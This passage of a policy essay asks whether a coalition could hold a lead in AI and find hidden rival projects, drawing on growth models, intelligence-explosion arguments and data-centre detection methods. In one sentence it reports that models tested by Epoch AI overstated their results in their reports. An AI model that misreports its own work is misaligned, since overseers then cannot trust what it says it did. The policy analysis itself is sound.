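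Some of the coalition's most likely members may already doubt that they can keep such capabilities to themselves. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster AI-driven attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the warning to mean that the alliance no longer thinks these capabilities can be restricted to benign users.

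### What it costs to keep a model back

A leader can keep its best models to itself for longer by not selling them. Followers then can't train their own models on the answers, and may not know what the leader's models can do. But one company's restraint achieves little if another sells something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers in the same month that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and AISI counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A coalition would therefore need all its companies to withhold their best models at the same time.

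A government that wanted the best models for itself would also have to replace the AI companies' income. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Investors provide that money because they expect the companies to sell the results. Without those sales, the government would have to pay for much of the next generation of models, or the lead would shrink because the companies couldn't buy enough chips.

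Customers provide feedback as well as money. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training their models directly on that feedback. A leader that served only a few government agencies would lose most of it.

The company could sell an older model and keep the newest for the coalition. But if Moonshot's free models stay about three months behind the newest model, a company that sells only models more than three months old is charging for something no better than a free download. Raschka's 93 days are therefore a rough limit on how long a company can hold back its newest model before customers have a reason to leave. The limit would be longer if withholding the model also slowed Moonshot down.

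## Could a lead grow instead of shrinking?

A three-month lead would matter more if AI research moved faster, and AI itself may speed it up. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so a better model shortens the work of making the next one. If each new model speeds up research by more than the remaining problems grow harder, progress keeps accelerating, which is the argument for an intelligence explosion. The explosion would slow down when something other than research labour ran short, such as chips for experiments. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, only compute limits the pace. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect something like an intelligence explosion, but Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

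An explosion could widen the gap between a leader's software and a follower's. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) cites an estimate that better AI software has recently been worth a doubling of compute every six months. As a rough illustration, suppose a model lets the leader automate research and progress four times as fast, with a doubling every month and a half. If a follower with as many chips builds an equally good model three months later, the leader's software will have doubled twice by then and be four times as effective as the follower's. At the old pace, it would have been only 1.4 times as effective. If the follower takes a year, the leader's software will have doubled eight times and be 256 times as effective.

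The follower in this example is still only three months or a year behind, because it goes through the same steps later. Automated research makes that lead more valuable but not longer. The lead grows only if something also slows the follower down, such as a shortage of chips.

### When the larger economy grows faster

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applies similar reasoning to whole economies. He asks whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls his conclusions tentative.

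Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here includes the automation of physical work, to change this. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which are in effect more workers and would produce more output to spend. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

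He illustrates the idea with this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose the world consists of two blocs with outputs of 55 and 45, and *k* is 1/1100. The larger bloc initially grows at 5 per cent a year and the smaller at about 4.1 per cent.

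| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 10 | 110 | 76 | 59% |
| 19 | 1,100 | 202 | 84% |
| 19.9 | 11,000 | 242 | 98% |

The larger bloc needs ten years to double its output, then five, then two and a half. Its share of the world economy changes little for most of the period, then rises to almost 100% in about a year. The equation gives it infinite output at year 20, which is impossible, so the curve can only describe growth before some physical limit.

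The smaller bloc ends up with 2 per cent of world output, but it is more than five times as rich as when it started. It can buy more chips, and if a dangerous model needs a fixed amount of compute, the bloc is better able to build one. The larger bloc could spend far more on surveillance and weapons, but it would still have to use them, because becoming relatively poor doesn't stop an outsider from training a model.

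The larger bloc's lead in time doesn't grow either. The smaller bloc takes 4.4 years to grow from 45 to 55, and from then on it follows the same path as the larger bloc, 4.4 years behind.

### What the growth argument assumes

The result depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If neither bloc could grow faster than 10 per cent a year, the larger would reach that limit first and gain a little share before the smaller reached it too. The larger bloc's share would then stay at about 61 per cent. For it to reach 90 per cent, both blocs would have to keep accelerating until their output doubled about every 17 months. Davidson thinks much faster growth is physically plausible, with labour and infrastructure eventually doubling in weeks.

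The example also leaves out trade. If the two blocs traded so freely that each one's growth depended on their combined output, they would grow at the same rate and the larger bloc would stay at 55 per cent. Davidson notes that the United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before this strategy works. He thinks an AI lead might raise the United States' share above half, since Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

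No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover. It could also reduce the cost by separating gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate terms that preserved its advantage.

He finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new methods that everyone else can then copy, and copying is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century. He thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, because it showed what they could do. Rivals can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

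The leader's own companies would also want to spread the technology. Davidson imagines workers in Germany following instructions from American AI to make advanced robots with German machines. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects companies to make most of the new physical technology abroad. The first robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer.

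He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc extending its chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try it. Members of a winning bloc would have some reason to fear that a majority of the bloc might later do the same to the remaining members.

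Davidson adds that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. That might help a dominant country stay dominant, but it would not help a coalition that has to stop a data centre next year.

His conclusion is somewhat circular for such a coalition. To make its lead grow, the coalition would need to control what its companies and allies sell and what outsiders steal. Those are many of the powers it hoped to get from the lead.

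### A hundredfold gap in a simulation

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a more detailed model by Tobias Sytsma in 2026. Sytsma studies "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

In the model, four gaps between a leader and a follower determine the gap in their incomes. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and other equipment for running AI. The fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, matters when investment is slow.

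With plenty of hardware, and once the leader's initial head start has faded, two equations describe the contest. Here *x* is the technology gap and *z* the deployment gap:

rate of change of *x* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*

rate of change of *z* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*

The two λ terms measure how each gap affects its own growth. If λ<sub>x</sub> is negative, imitation closes the technology gap. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than others can copy it, as in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much a country learns by using AI widely, and ρ measures how much having better AI increases a country's use of it.

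The gaps shrink if λ<sub>x</sub> + λ<sub>z</sub> is below zero and λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is greater than βρ, which means copying has to be stronger than the loop between use and improvement. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead disappears because λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is 0.0625 and βρ is only 0.005. In another, both λ terms are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Each gap would close on its own, but the lead grows because λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> is only 0.04 and βρ is 0.81.

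Sytsma considers four cases, combining plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gap between leader and follower without changing whether it grows. When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI as widely as it wants, which limits the gap at first. But the leader can spend its extra income on chips, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. If the leader gains more from this loop than the follower gains by catching up in technology and hardware, the shortage protects the leader. Slow investment delays this loop but doesn't necessarily stop it.

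Nobody knows the right values for most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. After 20 years, its income was at least 100 times the follower's in 2,024 runs, just over half. If two economies start equal, reaching that gap in 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

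This is not evidence that a hundredfold gap has an even chance of happening, because most runs assumed the self-reinforcing technology of an intelligence explosion. Sytsma drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which put about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs in that group. About 78 per cent of them (1,942) produced a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent (82) of the other 1,500 or so. Nearly all of those 82 gaps came through the hardware loop, and only two came from the loop between use and improvement alone.

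Sytsma set the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap between the two sides after copying. Sytsma chose a quarter for simplicity. The main dispute is whether the leader could keep that much of the extra speed, or any of it.

With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap only from 46 per cent to 62 per cent. About a fifth of runs moved back towards equality however long the head start was. If the model is roughly right, a coalition should care more about whether copying narrows the gap faster than self-improvement widens it than about whether it is six months ahead or twelve.

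A coalition would also have to wait years for economic dominance. Sytsma's shorter summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap through an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three. Without an explosion, the median was about 14.5 years. While it waited, the coalition would have to stop dangerous projects by some other means.

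### If the follower acts late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do. In the main test, the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then adopts a policy and keeps it. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets and reduces what it learns from use. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within 20 years.

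| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Starting denial sooner helped most when there was an explosion. In those cases, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower applied it early, and that share fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but the results support this better for explosions than for other cases. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and tripling the strength of denial at a fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

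The test also assumes that the follower can carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of the leader's income may be unable to restrict the leader's chips unless it controls something the leader needs. A follower that understood this would have reason to act while it still had some leverage.

The model has other limits. It assumes that AI can replace all human labour, works reliably and stays under its owner's control. It leaves out third countries and alliances, and it holds the strength of each effect constant. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in the current model would settle at some very large size. The gap is also one of income, and Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can compel others by force.

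### Leaks at human speed

Davidson doesn't know how hard it would be to block diffusion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already suggested that blocking it might become easier, because research could speed up enormously while leaks and spying did not.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if AI speeds up progress enough, a short lead might let one project dominate. He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but with progress spread among too many competing projects for any one to dominate. He accepted their forecast of the speed. But several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years at 10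 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times, might be worth as much as those 30 years.

A project could gain a growing lead even if the rest of the world combined made more discoveries. In Kokotajlo's simple model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The other projects may know far more in total, but they also keep secrets from one another. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most discoveries to use, and it can keep extending its lead.

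This works only while the project keeps its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected people to leak and spy at only a slightly higher rate than before, because they would still be people working in companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four more years to make its own. Britain had failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project. Investors or a government could fund the project for about five years, so it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries.

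He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also suggested that a project with well-aligned AI might use such an advantage to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects, which comes close to policing.

One objection was that the followers could pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face, so research is harder to pool than trade is. He added that a successful pool would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That wouldn't help a small coalition if the pool formed against it.

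Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious problem, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year, so the rivals need three years to catch up. If general progress becomes ten times as fast, the rivals make 1,000 a year and catch up in less than four months, although the project has lost none of its secrets.

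He compared the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for published research. A project that makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses would struggle to keep a three-year lead while everyone sped up. Kokotajlo now thought his argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least where many projects share the progress.

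A commenter argued that if technology speeds up and spying doesn't, a leader can accumulate more discoveries before rivals steal them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the forces that shrink leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, thought a major power could plausibly get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could. On that view, a coalition led by a large state has a better chance than any laboratory.

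The rate of theft limits how far ahead in time the leader can be. Suppose a rival steals a complete copy of the leader's best model once a year and can use it immediately. The leader is then never more than a year ahead. But if research is moving ten times as fast as it does now, that year contains ten years of progress at today's pace, and a single theft gives all of it to the rival.

A coalition needs a technical lead that is both large and long-lasting. More discoveries would give it better tools, but its governments might not have time to use even an enormous advantage if it lasted only four months.

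### How much of AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed a way to track this. It estimated that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while a human supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

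Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. One copy of Claude studied how people and AI carried them out, and another rated how far AI had taken over the work. The ratings are weak evidence for the exact percentage because the company's own model was grading its own contribution. The rise since February is more convincing, although it could be exaggerated if Claude's grading became more generous.

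If AI instantly did the 26 per cent of the work it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the true figure could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI but did not believe it was going twice as fast. That is still some way short of the fourfold acceleration in Sytsma's calculation.

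Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next, using difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt, The Decoder reports. Yet OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

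AI did much worse when it had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but even their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. The models also overstated their results in their reports.

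The two sets of findings are compatible. Anthropic measured the work its researchers do, much of which is coding, running experiments and fixing what breaks, whereas Epoch AI tested whether a model could find a new idea by itself. If progress comes mostly from trying many small improvements, today's AI may already be able to speed it up a good deal. If it depends on new methods, humans still determine how fast it goes. Epoch AI's result concerns one method and could soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the testing organisation METR, adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

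Anthropic's figures also show how much a short lead can matter while automation is spreading. If a follower was on the same path but six months behind, its AI led less than 1 per cent of its research in August, while Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's. The follower would reach 26 per cent the following February, unless someone cut off its chip supply, which would delay it, or gave it a copy of Claude, which would speed it up.

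## Could the coalition find hidden AI projects?

The coalition can stop only the projects it knows about, however long its lead. Most large AI projects now make little effort to hide. Their owners apply for building permits, tell investors about new data centres and publish their models. A project that expected the coalition to attack it would be more careful, so its data centres would probably be harder to find than today's.

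### What a large project gives away

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts of electricity. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the owner needs large equipment to bring in the power and carry the heat away. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken over time also show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, which can be months or years before the whole site is running.

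Satellites can also record heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image that shows where heat escapes from a site in Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But that site mines Bitcoin, and chips that train AI give off heat in the same way, so heat alone may not distinguish the two. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

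Chip purchases also leave traces. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Public records can expose even small purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months.

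Customs records can point to large-scale smuggling when two countries' figures disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An analyst can infer that chips have probably gone to China, but not which building they are in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is computing power equal to that of one H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, is enough for six projects of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

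A large project also needs people. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Spies, whistleblowers and careless employees could reveal what images can't, such as what a model is for and how close it is to completion. Intercepted messages can supply some of the same information, but they are less useful if the staff work on an isolated network and don't discuss the project outside it.

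### How small is too small to see?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these clues weaken as a site gets smaller. They rely partly on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 MW, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller sites. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Typical cooling equipment |
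|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 of these chips fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers beside a small building looks unusual.

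Clymer's result is a single piece of open research, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Clymer did not test his program against people trying to defeat it. If owners conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

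The owner of a hidden data center could try putting it under the sea, in a mine or in an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that someone could technically put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that large training runs need a great deal of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult there. A mine is easier for technicians, and an industrial building is easier still because trucks and workers come and go all the time. The owner would still need power, which a state might generate on site, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

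The coalition also needs permission to use some of the most useful methods. It can photograph any country from orbit, but it needs access to a country's airspace to fly drones there and electricity companies' help to read their records. If a state refuses to cooperate, the coalition has to rely mostly on satellites, intercepted messages, spies and records held abroad. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally.

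The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that even if China had signed an agreement with the United States, it could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in a comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that both governments are competent and that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. The group put an 80 per cent probability on that range. Its median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

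That is fifteen times the 100,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to hide at one site. But China could spread the chips over many sites, and the scenario assumes that the world has far more chips than it does now. The group's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain. Without any agreement, the coalition would probably know less, because China would not have to declare the chips it openly owned.

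### Searching the power grid

Electricity records are much more useful in a country that wants to help. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) worked out how American inspectors might look for clusters of sixteen H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave unmonitored. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 typical American homes, which is too much to hide in a house's electricity use. Most businesses use far less power when they are closed, so a cluster with its own meter would usually stand out among them as well.

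Electricity companies have searched for hidden users of about this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility, BC Hydro, located the thieves by comparing the power flowing into parts of its network with the total on its customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. A power company can tolerate the remaining theft more easily than a coalition could tolerate hidden AI projects.

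A careful group would put its chips behind the electricity meter of a factory or office that already used a lot of power. Parshall assumes that, to avoid suspicion, the site would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the chips. Under that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could hide sixteen chips, so inspectors would have to visit some of them.

Suppose the group wants to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took, within two years. It would need about 130 hidden clusters. If inspectors visit a share *s* of the possible hosts, chosen at random, their chance of missing every cluster is about (1 − *s*)<sup>130</sup>. Visiting 2.3 per cent of the hosts reduces that chance to 5 per cent and takes fewer than 3,000 inspections a year. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year.

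Smaller runs are harder to catch because there are fewer clusters for inspectors to find. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the group needs only about 13 clusters, and the inspectors need about 24,000 visits a year. By the same arithmetic, a run at the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would need one or two clusters, and inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of the hosts for the same 95 per cent chance. These figures also assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips.

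Parshall's method relies on trustworthy meters and leaves out sites that generate their own power. It could help the American or Japanese government find a group hiding in its own country, but it would not help the coalition find a project run by a state that controls both the meters and access to the sites.

### Why hidden projects get harder to find

Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find. Barnett describes several ways the coalition could lose this advantage. Smugglers could spread chips without leaving normal sales records, and governments that expect a ban could stockpile them. Governments may also keep chips in military data centres that they won't let others inspect. New chips would be easier to track than those already sold, because they come from so few factories.

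Distributed training would let a project use many small sites. In ordinary training, all the chips work on one version of the model and exchange updates after every batch of data, so developers prefer to put them in one building. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. They exchange much less data, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that a draft agreement by the author's colleagues did not deal with this threat adequately.

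Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although competent operators might disguise them. Another defence is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Each site must hold a complete copy of the model, so a memory limit forces the developer to use a smaller model and train it for longer. According to Parshall, the draft agreement's limit of 1,280 gigabytes would raise the number of sixteen-chip sites needed for a 10<sup>27</sup> run from about 1,300 to nearly 34,000. For a 10<sup>26</sup> run, it would only raise the number from 131 to 298. A determined state could also solder extra memory onto its chips.

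Better algorithms weaken every detection method that depends on a project's size. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,235 after four years (100,000 ÷ 3<sup>4</sup>). At the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, it would need about 28 after two years (100,000 ÷ 60<sup>2</sup>).

A site with 1,235 chips could have the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 28 would use about as much electricity as 40 homes. The project would drop below 10,000 chips, where Clymer's program stopped working, after about two years at the slow rate and seven months at the fast one. Both calculations assume the outsider learns new methods as soon as anyone discovers them, so an outsider that lagged behind would take longer to shrink its project.

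The coalition could try to slow this decline by restricting research into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project proposes doing this while letting the world's supply of chips grow, reasoning that a covert project can pick up other people's algorithms but not their chips. This would keep a covert project small relative to everyone else, but it could still build a dangerous model if it already had enough chips. The coalition would also have to find secret research as well as secret computers.

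If a dangerous model were the size of today's largest open models, a stolen copy would fit within the draft agreement's memory limit. The thief could then run it on equipment that the coalition had decided not to look for.

### What would better AI add?

AI can examine far more material than human analysts can. Researchers at Peking University and Alibaba used it to search 7.56 terabytes of satellite images and map 319,972 solar installations and 91,609 wind turbines across China, according to Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI*. A coalition could use similar systems to check every new industrial building in a country each week. But data centres are harder to identify than solar panels, which have to face the sky, because a data centre can sit under an ordinary roof. Even a better model cannot find the chips if the image contains no sign of them.

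AI may help more by connecting clues that mean little separately. A factory might use slightly more power at night than expected, its shipping company might have no other customers, and three chip engineers might have moved to the same small town. An analyst would be unlikely to notice all three, but a system that read electricity records, customs forms and intercepted messages together might. A coalition that led in hacking might also be able to break into a utility's network and take records the utility refused to share.

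Whether AI could find a hidden project by searching records would depend on what the records contained. If the project has its own generator and its staff never mention it electronically, the coalition has to get somebody close to the site or recruit someone who works there, since it has no treaty inspectors to send. AI might help an intelligence officer choose whom to approach, but that person still has to be willing to talk.

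The outsider can use AI too. It could invent thousands of suspicious-looking purchases to distract the coalition from its real ones. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available while flooding the world with disinformation and noise, and concludes that human sources will matter more as a result. It also warns that counterintelligence services might predict where foreign officers will meet those sources, using tools like those police have tried for predicting crime.

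If AI takes over much of the research, a secret project will need fewer scientists, and the coalition will have fewer people to recruit as informants. Some workers would be harder to replace with AI. Parshall estimates that each sixteen-chip cluster needs a technician's attention about once a year, so a project with 130 clusters would keep one or two people busy with repairs alone. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment.

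### How reliable does detection have to be?

If the coalition had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 20 independent projects, it would still have a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one. To reduce that to 5 per cent, it would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of finding each project.

Combining methods could in theory find nearly all hidden projects. If satellites and human sources each independently find 95 per cent of projects, together they will miss only one in 400. In practice, a project that evades one method often evades others. An underground site with its own reactor would be hard to find from either satellite images or electricity records, and a government that can build one can probably screen its staff thoroughly for informants.

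A lower detection rate might still discourage people from starting projects. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, which says that a rational actor will cheat only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A company that expects to gain $1 billion if its forbidden model stays hidden, and to lose $4 billion if the coalition finds it, should give up once the chance of being caught reaches 20 per cent. A government might value a hidden model at 19 times what it would lose if caught, because it thinks the model would secure its independence. It would go ahead unless the chance of being caught was at least 95 per cent.

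The coalition may not need near-perfect detection to deter companies, because it can make their losses from being caught larger than their gains from a hidden project. It needs much better detection to deter governments that expect advanced AI to decide their future, and these governments also have the most means of hiding. Deterrence also depends on what outsiders believe, so secret detection methods deter nobody until the coalition reveals that it has them, and revealing them helps outsiders avoid them.

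### Seeing a breakthrough that isn't there

A coalition that searches harder will also raise more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Suppose 20 forbidden projects are hidden among them, and a test finds 19 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate sites. The test would produce between 100 and 300 false alarms, so only about 6 to 16 per cent of flagged sites would be real targets. The coalition would have to investigate every flagged site before it could safely attack any.

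In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe one another well enough for this to work. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a new kind of Chinese model and do nothing until China had won.

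Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress in algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though DeepSeek was publishing its models openly. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret and too widely spread among laboratories for them to follow. Spying may also provoke a rival, which cannot easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to check on its project or steal it. If each side fears that the other will strike on weak evidence, both have a reason to strike early.

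The MAIM proposal says that cyber espionage against a rival's project would be relatively easy. It calls for states to develop ways to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely serves consumers. It also expects AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when developers might need fewer chips or less centralized sites. An AI Frontiers article objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

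The reply is fairly strong while the most advanced projects still need tens of thousands of chips and large teams, because spies can look for both. A coalition could also avoid some difficult judgements by forbidding every unmonitored cluster above a certain size. Its analysts would then only have to show that such a cluster existed, without estimating how close its owner was to superintelligence. But they would have to judge algorithms again once a dangerous project could fit below the limit, and by Barnett's figures that could happen within a few years or much sooner.

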